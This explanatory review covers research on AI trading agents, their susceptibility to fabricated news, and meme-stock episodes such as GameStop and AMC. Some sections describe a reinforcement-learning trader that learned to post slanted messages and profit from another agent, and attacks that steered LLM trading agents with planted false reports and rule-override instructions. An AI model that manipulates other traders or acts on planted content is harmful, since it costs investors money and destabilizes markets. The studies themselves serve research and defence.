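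The studies disagree partly because they tested different models. The table above includes models that would support either conclusion, and a study that tested only Google's would have found no bubbles. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), however, the average price across all the models tested rose above the fundamental value of 14 in the early rounds and then fell back, as it does with human traders. Pairing a bubble-prone model with a steadier one often reduced the mispricing, but some pairs did as badly as the worse model alone. Changing the instructions could enlarge or suppress the bubbles, so whoever writes an agent's instructions has some influence over how it behaves in a boom.

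A simulation with today's strongest models cannot substitute for a crowd of retail investors either. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) put three OpenAI models in a standard laboratory auction, and the smallest and least capable one traded most like people. Wang, Xu and Zhang had also found that larger models trade less like people.

### A trader that could also post

None of these traders could tell the others a story. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025), David Byrd, a computer scientist at Bowdoin College, gave one trader this ability. He used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions more or less at random and gradually favours those that raise its reward. The reward here was the change in the value of the trader's holdings.

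About every 30 seconds, the program chose how many shares to buy or sell and set the tone of a post on a scale from −1 to 1. A small language model then wrote the post. A second trader read a sample of posts about once a minute, labelled each positive, neutral or negative, and traded in the direction of the prevailing tone. Both traded against real Nasdaq orders that Byrd replayed for eight companies and one index fund over five days. He ran 180 trials in which the program could only trade and 180 in which it could also post.

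With posting, the program's average daily profit across the nine securities rose about 50 per cent, from $533 to $803. The second trader's average loss grew 14 per cent, from $17.30 to $19.75. Nobody had told the program to manipulate anyone, and it had no information about what its two numbers meant. Both facts would complicate any question of legal responsibility.

The dollar amounts are weaker evidence than the percentages that the program profited at the reader's expense. The program gained $270 and the reader lost an extra $2.45, so nearly all of the gain came from somewhere else. The reader's orders may have moved prices in a direction that let the program trade profitably against the replayed orders, which came from a past day and could not react. The program may also have learned a better trading strategy in the second set of trials.

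Chance is a third possible explanation for the $270 improvement. For most of the securities, profit in a single trial typically differed from the average by well over $1,000. If each security had 20 independent trials, the improvement has a standard error of roughly $200, so a difference of that size could easily arise even if the posts had no effect. Profit rose for seven of the nine securities, but fell from $742 to $299 for Google and turned into a small loss for the software company Palantir.

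Byrd also tested the program on the same stretch of trading it had trained on. In an earlier test without posts, it averaged more than $500 on familiar data and $20 on a later part of the same day. Much of its skill was therefore specific to that hour, and the benefit of posting might shrink just as much in new conditions. The trader that read the posts could not learn, so it kept following the prevailing tone however much money it lost. A person, or a program that learned from its losses, might start to ignore the feed. Byrd proposes replacing the reader with a trader that learns, to find out how much manipulation it would take before it ignored the posts.

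The experiment shows that a profit-seeking program can be given control over posts without anyone choosing how it will use them. It is less clear whether the program found a pump-and-dump strategy, because profits alone are not enough to tell whether it bought, posted positive messages and then sold.

### How readily AI traders act on false news

Byrd's naive reader is less artificial than it sounds, because ordinary customers now own programs that read the news and trade. Interactive Brokers and Public.com have followed Robinhood in letting customers connect AI agents to their accounts, according to Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*. Robinhood alone reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September. (This is Nitesh Saxena of Texas A&M University, not the Maxime Saxena who ran the forecasting markets.)

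Wang and Saxena measured how often false information changed such an agent's decisions. Their main agent used GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, to choose whether to buy, sell or hold each of 15 US shares. They recorded its decision on ordinary data, added one fabricated item to its news, and asked again. Fabricated news changed 62 per cent of decisions. Planted instructions designed to make a model abandon its rules, which are the usual concern of AI security research, changed 14 per cent. When the researchers repeated the question 150 times with nothing added, the decision never changed, so random variation does not explain these changes.

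The gap makes sense because ordering the agent to ignore its strategy conflicts with its task, while a report about a company is the kind of information its strategy uses. The agent cannot check whether the report is true.

Success varied widely with the type of report. In the main test, specific false claims changed 79 per cent of decisions, and vague statements about sentiment changed 51 per cent. In a second test, which imitated seven kinds of market event, reports about a share's narrative or momentum changed the fewest decisions, at 26 per cent, and only about half of those changes were in the intended direction. Bubbles tend to depend on stories of this kind, so the overall figure of 62 per cent probably overstates how easily a promoter could talk agents into one. However, favourable false reports were more effective than unfavourable ones in every matched pair. Most of the agents held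 no shares at the time, so they could buy on good news but had nothing to sell on bad news.

Using a stronger model only partly reduced the effect of false items. On the five strongest false items, GPT-4o-mini changed its decision 65 per cent of the time, GPT-4o 44 per cent and the reasoning model GPT-5 45 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every false item when the researchers set the items apart with a label, but changed 46 per cent of its decisions when the same items appeared as ordinary headlines. Tests that label false items can therefore understate a model's susceptibility to them.

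The arrangement of several models into one system mattered more. Wang and Saxena compared four arrangements on eight shares:

- A single agent changed 75 per cent of its decisions.
- Three analysts who debated for two rounds before a trader acted did no better, at 74 per cent.
- A chain of news analyst, risk evaluator and trader cut the figure to 28 per cent.
- Three analysts reporting separately to an aggregator, which then advised the trader, cut it to 9 per cent.

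In the debate, the analysts talked one another into agreement, and the trader took their agreement as confirmation. The aggregator compared the false report with the other analysts' readings and passed on a hedged summary. It matched the single agent on all eight ordinary decisions, so it did not resist the false report merely by refusing to trade, though only one of those eight decisions was a trade.

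Other studies from 2026 report different figures. Wang and Saxena report that AutoRedTrader, which refines misinformation using the target's responses, succeeded 27 per cent of the time on Bitcoin data. A study of four multi-agent arrangements concluded that none is inherently robust, while another found that choosing the arrangement and instructions well reduces the effect of planted posts. The percentages are hard to compare because the experiments used different agents, assets and definitions of success.

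All of Wang and Saxena's agents saw the false report, whereas a real campaign could easily fail to get its report seen. None saw genuine coverage of the same company contradicting it. The 62 per cent figure describes only the agents' decisions, which could not move prices. The sums involved suggest why the effect on prices matters. Over a two-month replay of real prices, each favourable false report led an agent to commit about $16,000 of its available $20,000. About 63 such agents would spend $1 million, as much as the 5,000 believers in the earlier example spent between them.

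### From decisions to prices

In two simulations, the agents' orders also move the price. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, mixed language-model traders with traders who bought and sold at random. The asset's value started at 100, jumped to 120 and then dropped to 90. With neutral news, the price followed the value more closely as the share of language models grew. The researchers then gave every agent eight comments each round, all claiming that the stated value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. With only language models in the market, the average gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as with only random traders.

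The damage grew with the number of AI traders because they made the same mistake at the same time. If the errors of N traders have variance v and any two traders' errors have correlation c, then

variance of the average error = v × (c + (1 − c) ÷ N)

If traders' errors are unrelated, the variance of the average error across 100 traders is 1 per cent of a single trader's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is 50.5 per cent, and even a million traders would barely reduce it further. Ross and colleagues compared seven models' responses to 64 market scenarios and estimated that the variance could not fall below about half of a single trader's, however many traders there were. More capable models also resembled one another more, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference to how similar they were. Seven models are a small sample to generalise from,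 but if the pattern holds, using models from several suppliers would not restore the disagreement that helps to keep prices sensible.

This result and the one from the forecasting markets, where mixing models led to bubbles, seem to conflict because they concern different dangers. In the forecasting markets, models that all calculate a value of $60 keep the price there, and adding trend-followers destabilizes it. The danger here is that all the models accept the same false premise, which leaves none to trade against it.

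However, the commentary in this experiment included an instruction to trade on the lower estimate as well as a story, and the agents received it every round with nothing to contradict it. The commentary was also pessimistic, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about whether an optimistic story could hold a price up.

Wang and Saxena's other paper, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), examines how many agents it takes to move a price. They first recorded how three recent models responded to a false report about a company whose shares they held. Two models sold every time, and the third, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, sold in 77 per cent of cases. When the models sold, they sold all or nearly all their shares. Wang and Saxena then simulated an hour of trading in a share worth $100, with each agent holding 300 shares and making a trading decision every four minutes.

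With 100 agents following the policy of the Chinese model DeepSeek, the false report caused a crash, meaning a fall of at least 5 per cent, in 2 per cent of runs. With 200 agents, it caused one in 92 per cent of runs. With 400, it caused one in every run, whichever model the agents followed, and the price fell by nearly 10 per cent on average. The 400 agents held 120,000 shares in total, but selling the same number steadily over ten minutes lowered the price by only 2.6 per cent. The larger fall occurred because all the agents sold all their shares within one four-minute cycle. When agents instead made decisions on their own schedules, every one to ten minutes, 400 of them caused a crash in only 13 per cent of runs, though 600 still caused one in 97 per cent.

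The price recovered within minutes, which makes this a price shock. Any other outcome was unlikely because the simulation includes traders who know the share is worth $100 and buy whenever it is cheaper. The models by De Long and colleagues and by Abreu and Brunnermeier explain why such traders may hold back in a real market, but Wang and Saxena did not simulate this hesitation. Their market was also thin. A market five times as deep needed about 1,500 agents for a near-certain crash, equivalent to about 1 per cent of Robinhood's agentic accounts all trading the same share on one model's decisions.

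Some models respond cautiously to false reports. In response to two well-known past hoaxes, gpt-5.6-luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions and usually replied that the report needed confirmation, but it sold all its shares in response to a third hoax. Gemini's caution was partly due to having memorised the real events. When it read one of these hoaxes almost in its original form, it sold in 28 per cent of decisions and often named the real event. After the researchers changed a single name, it sold in 96 per cent.

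### Agents that both post and trade

A market can produce a self-feeding bubble only if its agents read posts, trade, see the price change and post again. *Shachi* (2025) describes StockAgent, an early simulation of this kind in which 50 agents trade two invented shares for ten days and can read and write posts on a forum. The fullest attempt is *TwinMarket* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

One study created 100 investors, all run by OpenAI's GPT-4o, with personalities drawn from 639 real users of the Chinese investment site Xueqiu. One investor might, for example, sell winning investments too early and hold losing ones too long. Over five simulated months in 2023, the agents traded ten indexes made from the 50 largest and most liquid Shanghai shares, and their orders set the prices. Each day an agent read posts by investors who traded in similar ways, with popular and recent posts first.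 It voted on them or reposted them, looked up news, traded and wrote its own views. GPT-4o scored how optimistic each agent's stated beliefs were.

Optimism and prices rose together and then fell together. Yang and colleagues interpret this as the feedback between prices and enthusiasm that Shiller described, occurring in a market with only AI traders. Nobody planted a story, so sincere posts by AI agents may be enough to start this feedback.

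The evidence for the forum's role is weaker than the description suggests. Beliefs that rise along with prices could be a response to those prices, which the agents could see without reading any posts. Running the same market without the forum would test this, but the paper's main text reports no such run. Saxena and colleagues' forecasters produced much larger bubbles without any way to communicate. TwinMarket's agents also read real news from 2023, which may explain some of their shared optimism.

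A second experiment gives better evidence about stories because it includes a normal market for comparison. The researchers replaced some of the news with alarming rumours and sent them first to the best-connected agents. The ratio of sales to purchases rose from about 0.5 to 1.0, and agents valued the assets 27.5 per cent lower than agents in the normal market did. Prices dropped sharply but stayed stable in the normal market. Since the two markets differed in the rumours they received, the rumours very probably caused the fall. But these rumours were negative too, and they arrived as news, so the experiment does not separate the effect of what the agents read from the effect of what they then told one another.

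Researchers have not settled whether agents in real markets would follow one another like this. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on AI traders, cites Federal Reserve experiments in which language models copied others less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. It also cites a study in which models copied analysts' ratings they were shown. Economists have standard ways to measure herding from trading records, but none of the studies in the survey applied them to AI agents trading in a live market.

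## Meme stocks and the effect of online talk on share prices

The loop that TwinMarket simulated has already occurred in real markets. In January 2021, small investors on the Reddit forum WallStreetBets praised GameStop shares, bought them, posted their gains and attracted more buyers. Some observers later claimed that bots had joined in, but the best-known promoters were people. The episode therefore gives a baseline for how far a popular story can move a share price without AI.

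### GameStop in January 2021

GameStop sold video games from shops in malls, a shrinking business, and many professional investors were betting against it. Short interest is the number of shares investors have sold short and not yet bought back. It reached as much as 123 per cent of GameStop's float, the shares available for public trading, according to Benzinga's *What the SEC May Have Missed in Its Report on Meme Stock Volatility*. Short interest can exceed 100 per cent because after one fund borrows a share and sells it, the buyer's broker can lend it to a second fund, which sells it again.

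The story on the forum had two parts. Keith Gill, who posted videos as Roaring Kitty, had argued since 2019 that the shares were worth more than they cost, and he regularly published screenshots of his holding. Other members stressed that short sellers would eventually have to buy shares back, which would push up the price. This second argument was a guess about what other traders would do, as in Keynes's newspaper competition, and did not depend on GameStop's business.

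| Date in 2021 | Closing price | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January | $17.25 | |
| 13 January | $31.40 | The rise begins, two days after GameStop announces three new directors |
| 22 January | $65.01 | Short sellers are buying shares back |
| 26 January | $147.98 | After the close, Elon Musk posts a link to the forum |
| 27 January | $347.51 | Highest close |
| 28 January | $193.60 | The price passes $500 before the market opens, then brokers restrict buying |
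| 2 February | $90.00 | |
| 19 February | $40.59 | |
| 10 March | $265.00 | A second rise |

The number of accounts trading GameStop shares each day rose from fewer than 10,000 at the start of January 2021 to close to 900,000 by 27 January, according to Above the Law's *SEC's New Report on GameStop Stock Surge Is Pretty Wild* (2021). An average of 100 million shares changed hands each day from 13 to 29 January.

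Semenova and Winkler (2021), in *Reddit's self-organised bull runs*, calculated that a little over 750,000 people with $1,000 each could have bought the whole float at $17.25. That implies a float of about 44 million shares, so the average share changed hands more than twice a day. At the closing price on 27 January, the same purchase would have taken about 15 million people. But the latest buyers didn't have to buy the whole float at that price; they only had to outbid one another for the few shares that holders were willing to sell.

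GameStop is a better candidate for a bubble than for a price shock. Its share price fell by 74 per cent in the four trading days after its peak, which on its own would look like a shock, but it recovered to $265 in March and ended 2021 at about $148. It never returned to $17 that year, so at least some of the enthusiasm outlasted the crash.

### Squeezes and enthusiasm

A short squeeze happens when a rising price forces short sellers to buy. Suppose a fund borrows a share and sells it at $20. When the price reaches $60, the fund has lost $40, and its broker demands more cash as security. If the fund can't provide the cash, it has to buy a share at the market price and return it. Its purchase pushes the price up further, which can force other funds to buy too. These buyers don't need to believe any story, and they stop buying once they have returned what they borrowed.

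An options-driven squeeze, or gamma squeeze, works through call options, which give their owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a set date. A dealer who sells calls loses money if the share rises, so the dealer buys some shares as protection and adds more as the price climbs. For example, a dealer who has sold calls on 100,000 shares at $60 might hold 20,000 shares when the price is $40 and 90,000 when it is $100. The dealer buys the extra 70,000 shares because the price is rising, and those purchases push it higher.

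Most people blamed the first mechanism at the time. On 27 January, Roberts (2021) reported in *GameStop short squeeze* that the soaring price was forcing hedge funds to buy shares to cover their positions. Staff at the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), examined both mechanisms in a report that October.

The staff found that short sellers bought shares back during the rise. Vice's *SEC GameStop Frenzy Tested the Capacity and Resiliency of Stock Market* dates this buying to periods such as 22 to 27 January. However, these purchases were a small fraction of the total, and the price stayed high after their direct effects should have faded. The staff concluded that "positive sentiment, not the buying-to-cover" sustained the rise over several weeks (quoted in Fortune, 2021).

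SEC staff found no evidence of a gamma squeeze. Daily trading in GameStop options grew from $58.5 million on 21 January to $2.4 billion on 27 January, but most of the growth came from purchases of put options, which pay off when a share falls, and dealers were buying calls rather than selling them. Axios' *SEC debunks conspiracy theories about meme stock mania* (2021) reported that the staff also found no sign of "naked" shorting, in which funds sell shares they have not borrowed. Many forum members had taken the short interest above 100 per cent as proof of naked shorting.

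The conclusion about sentiment is weaker than it sounds because the staff inferred enthusiasm from purchases by people other than short sellers, and acknowledged that they could not determine why people bought. Short sellers may also have affected the price more than their share of the volume suggests, since a forced buyer accepts almost any price, and the jumps they caused may have drawn in other buyers. The law firm Goodwin (2021) complained that the report did little more than retell known events and explain market basics.

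Catheline (2022), in *GameStop a short squeeze*, compared the staff report with a response from a committee at Columbia University. He concluded that a short squeeze did happen but was small relative to total trading. He attributed most of the price rise to retail investors who expected to cause a squeeze, which he called "a form of self-fulfilling prophecy". On this account, forum users were largely wrong about how short sellers would raise the price, but it rose anyway because so many people bought expecting it to.

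### Talk that moves prices and talk that follows them

Bullish posts and a rising price tend to appear together. The posts may cause the rise, the rise may cause the posts, or news may cause both. Semenova and Winkler (2021), in *Social contagion and asset prices*, tried to separate these explanations using WallStreetBets posts from January 2012 to July 2020. Their sample ends before the GameStop episode because the forum had attracted fewer bots and less institutional attention until then. From 1.4 million posts, they kept 111,765 that mentioned exactly one share or fund. A language model labelled each one as bullish, bearish or neutral, and its labels matched human labels 70 per cent of the time.

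The timing of posts and returns suggests that the talk mostly followed prices. After a large return, posts about the share stayed more bullish for about five days. When posts were twice as likely to be bullish as bearish, the share's return was about 0.2 percentage points higher that day, but about 0.05 points lower the next day.

Forum members did influence one another, though. Suppose Ann posts about a share on Monday and Friday, and Bob posts about it on Wednesday. If both are bullish by the end of the week, the same news may have persuaded each of them separately. Semenova and Winkler replaced Bob's Wednesday opinion with the opinion predicted by his posts from before Monday, which that week's news can't have shaped. When the odds that peers were bullish doubled, the odds that a member in Ann's position was bullish rose by about 14 per cent. The effect disappeared when the researchers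 replaced the real peers with randomly chosen earlier posters, which supports their interpretation.

Peers' opinions affected how bullish users became about one and a half times as much as recent returns did, and the two reinforced each other. If peers were optimistic and the price then rose, users became more bullish than either fact alone would predict. Shiller's loop of rising prices and spreading stories works in the same way. The estimate can't be converted into a reproduction number because it measures changes of opinion among people who were already posting, not how many newcomers they recruited.

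Posters also appear to have traded on what they wrote. Semenova and Winkler matched 278 holdings shown in screenshots to earlier posts by the same people. The odds that a poster was betting on a rise rather than a fall were more than six times higher after a bullish post. Members gained status by showing extreme profits and losses, so those who posted screenshots may not be typical.

The most informative test of the effect on prices relies on which posts happened to become popular. Good news about a company should make most posts about it more bullish. But if a single bullish post goes viral, the average opinion barely changes, while the average weighted by number of comments rises a lot. The researchers used the gap between the two averages to predict returns in the following week. When the odds that a very popular post was bullish doubled, returns were about 0.4 percentage points higher.

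This is better evidence than a simple correlation that talk moves prices, but readers may comment most on the posts with the best arguments, in which case part of the effect would come from information, not popularity. An earlier draft, also titled *Reddit's self-organised bull runs* (2021), gave a price estimate with the opposite sign, so the result depends on the method. In the version published in 2025, Semenova and Winkler conclude that social media can destabilize markets, partly on the evidence that the forum was especially active around shares that rose steeply and then crashed. Members might also have discussed those shares more simply because they were drawn to volatile ones. The average effect of 0.4 points in a week is tiny beside the rise of GameStop, whose price increased twentyfold in a month, so it is a poor guide to the rare cases in which online talk and rising prices reinforce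 each other.

Barber and colleagues measured buying instead of talk. They picked out the shares whose number of Robinhood holders grew fastest each day, and found almost 5,000 of these surges between May 2018 and August 2020. The average loss over the following month was 4.7 per cent, but losses varied widely. After days when the number of holders grew by at least 10 per cent, the loss was 1.8 per cent. After the 45 most extreme surges, when it grew by at least 750 per cent, the loss was 19.6 per cent.

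Two findings suggest that these losses occurred because the buying itself had made the shares too expensive. Returns were negative even after surges that followed an overnight fall in the price, so the losses probably don't just reflect people buying shares that had just jumped and then fell back. The losses also occurred only at companies worth less than $1 billion, where small investors' purchases can most easily move the price.

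The Robinhood app listed the 20 shares with the largest price moves of the day, but left out companies worth less than $300 million. This cutoff allowed an unusually clear test of whether the list itself caused people to buy. Users bought more of the shares just above the cutoff than of shares just below it that had moved just as far. The companies hardly differed except in whether they could appear on the list, so the list very probably caused the extra buying. The effect didn't require a post or story, so some price rises that people attribute to a popular narrative may come from attention alone.

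Another way to tell information from hype is to check whether posts predict something they cannot cause. *Place Your Bets?* (Bradley, Hanousek and colleagues, 2024) examined the "due diligence" reports in which WallStreetBets members argue for buying a share. Before January 2021, the recommendations predicted both returns and later news about companies' profits. A forum post can't raise next quarter's profits, so the early reports must have contained some real information. After the GameStop episode, the reports lost this predictive power, and more of them argued that buying pressure would raise the price. The forum had meanwhile grown from one million followers in March 2020 to over eleven million by February 2022, and a larger audience for worse research helps promoters more than honest analysts.

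Ash's model is the least helpful for telling whether online talk moves prices or follows them, because Ash assumes that stories drive trading and then fits the model to the observed posts and prices. Bubbles were slower in the model under traditional news, but Ash did not observe this in a real market without social media. Ash also applied the model to Bitcoin between January 2017 and April 2018, using newspaper stories as well as tweets. UCLA Anderson Review reports that new theories about the price usually either took over the online conversation or died quickly. In the model, online talk can end a bubble as well as feed it, because stories about a crash set off selling.

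### Share sales that made part of the story true

GameStop used its high share price to raise money. It sold 3.5 million new shares in April 2021 and 5 million in June, for about $1.68 billion in total, which was more than the whole company had been worth at the start of January. The money came to about $22 for each of the roughly 76 million shares that then existed, so an investor who had paid $17.25 a share in early January now owned more than that in new cash alone.

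Gill's claim that the shares were too cheap in January became truer because people acted on it. The gain came from investors who paid about $157 per new share in April and $225 in June.

The cinema chain AMC was in more danger, having warned that it might run out of cash in early 2021. Its shares began that year at about $2 and closed at $62.55 on 2 June. The next day AMC sold 11.55 million new shares for $587 million, while warning investors not to buy unless they were prepared to lose all or most of their money. Investors' enthusiasm, which AMC's finances could not have revealed, probably helped it avoid the bankruptcy that some people had predicted from those finances alone. But it did not make the shares worth the price of about $51 that buyers paid in that sale, and those who held on until the end of 2023 lost more than 95 per cent.

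### Later meme stocks

On 12 May 2024, after about three years of silence, Gill posted a drawing of a man leaning forward in his chair. It made no claim about GameStop. The shares closed at $17.46 before the post and at $48.75 two trading days later, then fell to $22.21 by the end of that week. (GameStop had split each share into four in 2022, so the peak was equivalent to $195 in 2021.)

Gill then posted a screenshot on 2 June showing 5 million GameStop shares and 120,000 call options. The price doubled to $46.55 by 6 June, when he announced a live broadcast, and fell 39 per cent on the day of the broadcast. That morning, GameStop had reported weak sales and announced plans to sell more shares. Across May and June it sold 120 million shares for about $3.1 billion. Both rises reversed within days, so they look more like price shocks than bubbles, even though no false report started them.

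The episodes of 2025 varied more in length:

- Shares in Kohl's, a US department store chain, roughly doubled soon after trading opened on 22 July. They closed 38 per cent up and fell the next day.
- Beyond Meat, which makes plant-based meat, rose from $0.52 on 16 October to $3.62 three trading days later. It briefly passed $7 the next day, and most of the rise had gone by mid-November.
- Opendoor, which buys and sells houses online, rose from about $0.50 in late June to $3.21 on 21 July, after the fund manager Eric Jackson promoted it on X. It lost a large part of that gain within two weeks, but passed $10 in September.

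Opendoor's shares jumped again in September, when the company named a new chief executive. Jackson and many small shareholders had campaigned against the previous one, who resigned in August. As at AMC, shareholders brought together by a story changed the company itself, which makes it harder to say how much of the later price was a bubble.

### What made a share susceptible

Goodwin lists five features that SEC staff found in GameStop and other meme stocks: large price movements, large changes in volume, heavy short interest, frequent mentions on Reddit and significant media coverage. Investors could observe only short interest before a rise began, since the other four features describe the rise itself. The list also covers only shares that became meme stocks, with no comparison group of heavily shorted shares that did not.

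Among the conditions that may help online talk distort a share price, a small float (few shares available to trade) has the best support. Barber and colleagues found losses after surges only at smaller companies. Semenova and Winkler, however, found that changes in forum discussion tracked changes in small investors' share of trading most closely at very large companies such as Apple. Together, these results suggest that online talk can draw small investors into shares of any size of company, but that their buying distorts the price mainly when the company is small. Holders who refuse to sell shrink the float further. If the owners of 20 million of GameStop's 44 million available shares refused to sell at any price, new buyers would have to compete for the other 24 million.

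Heavy short interest means that some short sellers will be forced to buy shares back, and it gives the crowd an opponent. Having an opponent seems to have mattered more at GameStop in 2021, since short sellers did little of the buying but featured in much of the online talk. A price can also surge without extreme short interest. GameStop's almost tripled in two days in May 2024, when short sellers had bet against only about a quarter of its float.

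The evidence that options trading pushes up share prices is weaker. Options let someone with little money profit from a large number of shares, and Gill's 120,000 calls in 2024 covered 12 million shares. Dealers who sell calls could raise the price by buying shares to protect themselves, but the SEC staff looked for this effect in 2021 and did not find it. Heavy options trading may mostly be another sign that investors are already excited.

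A shared identity among holders is the hardest trait to measure, though it may explain why GameStop's price stayed high for most of 2021. People who see themselves as part of a group may hold on through a fall that would make an ordinary investor sell, and Semenova and Winkler found that members' opinions moved together. The response to Gill's 2024 drawing is more direct evidence. The drawing contained no information about the company, so its effect depended on who had posted it and how many people expected others to react. Gill had built his reputation over years, partly by showing that he kept his own money in the shares. An AI account could easily copy the drawing, but it would have to build or fake a similar record to give people the same reason to buy.

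## Studies of AI-written posts and automated accounts

After ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, some members of the WallStreetBets forum began posting text written by a language model. *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance* (Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on how share prices behaved around such posts. It compares the forum with Seeking Alpha, a subscription site for investment analysis, using text from June 2022 to December 2024. Seeking Alpha pays its authors, and its editors review each article before publication. On WallStreetBets, posts appear immediately, and one person can run several anonymous accounts.

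### How the researchers identified AI text

The researchers ran each text through GPTZero, a commercial detector based partly on how predictable the wording is. GPTZero estimates the probabilities that a text is human-written, AI-written or a mixture, and the researchers added the last two together.

To test GPTZero on financial writing, the researchers gave it 2,000 human texts from before ChatGPT and 17,124 imitations that three language models had written from newspaper articles. GPTZero classified 98 per cent of the texts correctly, but a detector that labelled every text as AI would have scored 90 per cent. The rival detectors scored between 76 and 81 per cent.

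False alarms matter more on the forum, where AI text is rare. Hirshleifer and colleagues cite a separate test in which GPTZero missed at most 5 per cent of AI texts and wrongly flagged at most 1 per cent of human ones, on passages of medium length or longer. If 400 of 10,000 posts were AI-written, GPTZero would at those limits flag 380 AI posts and 96 human ones, so about one flag in five would be wrong. Forum posts are also harder to classify because half of those in the study have fewer than 80 words, while the imitations had roughly 200. But GPTZero found almost no AI text on either site before ChatGPT existed, which suggests that it rarely flags human writing.

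Because the detector needs a reasonable amount of text, the researchers kept only forum messages of more than 50 words, which made up less than 9 per cent of the nearly 970,000 they had collected. The main results would therefore exclude any account that posted only short slogans.

GPTZero also classifies texts rather than accounts, so the study can't distinguish an automated account from a person using AI. One example is a post whose author claims to own 2,000 Intel shares and plans to buy 3,000 more with borrowed money. GPTZero gave it a 99.98 per cent probability of being AI-written. The author could be a promoter, a program or a sincere investor who asked a chatbot to liven up the text. Two-thirds of the forum's authors appear only once in the sample, which leaves little posting history to distinguish between these possibilities.

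### AI use rises after the buying

AI text made up less than 2 per cent of the forum sample until mid-2023 and about 7 per cent by December 2024. On Seeking Alpha it peaked at 13.7 per cent in late 2023, then fell to about 3 per cent after the site banned it.

Authors on Seeking Alpha seem to have used AI mainly to save research time. They were 22 per cent more likely to use it when writing about a company for the first time in six months, and they used it more for companies with little news coverage. Neither pattern appeared on WallStreetBets, where the probability of AI text was 44 per cent higher for shares that had ranked in the top tenth for net retail buying over the previous three days. The increase was 55 per cent when the researchers compared posts by the same member, so an influx of AI users during heavy buying does not fully explain it.

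These are large increases from a low base. The average probability on the forum was 3.6 per cent, so it rose to between 5 and 6 per cent after heavy buying. Among original posts, excluding replies, the average was 12.5 per cent, and heavy buying added at least 13 percentage points.

| | Seeking Alpha | WallStreetBets |
|---|---|---|
| Texts in the main sample | 57,581 | 64,848 |
| AI use after heavy retail buying | No clear change | 44 to 55% higher |
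| Link between a text's tone and the tone of its replies | No clear change with AI | At least twice as strong with AI |
| Odds of an extreme rise in the next five trading days, after AI text | 29% lower (weak evidence) | 44% higher |

### How readers replied

Bullish posts on WallStreetBets tend to get slightly more bullish replies, and this link was stronger when the post was AI-written. The researchers scored tone by counting positive and negative words. When a human post scored one point higher, its replies scored 0.08 points higher on average, compared with 0.17 for an AI post. The gap was larger when comparing posts by the same member, at 0.07 for human posts and 0.20 for AI posts.

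Even the stronger link did not exceed the usual one on Seeking Alpha, where replies moved by about 0.22 points whether or not AI had written the article. The comparison is rough because the researchers used different word lists for the two sites, but it suggests that AI posts brought agreement on the forum closer to the level on Seeking Alpha, which is less alarming than the word "contagion" implies. In a 2026 version of the paper, Hirshleifer and colleagues add that AI-assisted posts on the forum were associated with more emotional content.

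Replies that match a post's tone do not show that the post reached more people. In the epidemic model, a story spreads when each believer recruits more than one other person, so the number of replies is a more relevant measure. *Social Finance in the Age of AI* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same study, reported that AI posts on WallStreetBets drew 7 to 9 per cent more comments. In the December version, they drew about 13 per cent fewer, and the difference disappeared when the researchers compared posts by the same member. Neither version tracked whether commenters bought the share.

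### Extreme rises in the following week

The finding closest to a bubble concerns what the researchers call lottery events, days when a share's return is its highest in about a month and ranks in the top tenth of all shares. After a day with at least one AI-written post on WallStreetBets, the odds of a lottery event in the next five trading days were 44 per cent higher. A share that normally had a 5 per cent chance of such an event would then have a chance of about 7 per cent. Trading volume was also about 5 per cent higher than usual, and daily price swings were about 10 per cent larger.

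The estimate is imprecise because only about 1,200 combinations of a share and a day had an AI post. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a 1 per cent increase to a 106 per cent increase. Hirshleifer and colleagues contrast it with human posts, which had no statistically significant association with lottery events. However, the estimate for human posts was also positive, at about 15 per cent, and the two confidence intervals overlap so much that the effects may be the same.

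An extreme daily rise is also weak evidence of a bubble, since it could equally be a price shock or a pump. Shares did not, on average, earn unusual returns in the five days after an AI post, and the tone of AI posts did not predict returns over the next ten trading days. If extreme rises became more common while the average return stayed the same, something must have offset them, possibly more frequent large falls, which the researchers did not test for.

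### Whether the posts caused the rises

AI posts tend to come after heavy buying and before extreme price rises. Shiller's loop would produce this order, because early purchases inspire stories that bring in more buyers. But the same order would appear if heavy buying made a share volatile and gave people a reason to write about it, even if nobody acted on what they wrote.

The researchers adjusted for the number and tone of posts, company size, recent news, earnings announcements, and the share's return and volatility over the previous month. They did not adjust for the retail buying they had found to precede AI use. For a rough estimate of how much this matters, suppose that one day in ten follows heavy buying, and that heavy buying makes an AI post 50 per cent more likely and doubles the chance of an extreme rise. About 14 per cent of the days with AI posts would then follow heavy buying,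 compared with 10 per cent of other days. Extreme rises would be about 4 per cent more common after AI posts even if the posts had no effect. This is far less than 44 per cent, but enough to take the lower end of the confidence interval below zero.

Events on the day of the post may matter more. The adjustments for past returns and volatility stop the day before, so an unexpected announcement that morning could have prompted the AI posts and kept the price volatile all week. In Peng and colleagues' earlier draft, the odds of a lottery event were 57 per cent higher on the day of the AI post but only 32 per cent higher over the next five trading days, which is a reason to suspect this. They acknowledged that, because forum posts appear instantly, AI may be producing stories in response to price movements earlier in the day.

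Days when people could not use AI would provide a stronger test. Hirshleifer and colleagues cite research that used ChatGPT outages to study informed trading. If AI posts cause extreme price rises, those rises should become rarer when an outage stops the posts without reducing investors' enthusiasm. Without such a test, the forum results are at least as consistent with AI accompanying speculation as with AI causing it.

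### When AI articles carry information

AI-written articles on Seeking Alpha seem to have contained useful information. When an AI article was one standard deviation more bullish than average, the share's return over the next five trading days was 0.35 percentage points higher than after an equally bullish human article. Returns after bullish human articles were slightly low, so the gain linked to the AI article's own tone was about 0.2 points. If the article had merely excited people, the price would probably have reversed in the following five days, but it did not do so significantly. Small investors' purchases also predicted returns better on days with AI articles.

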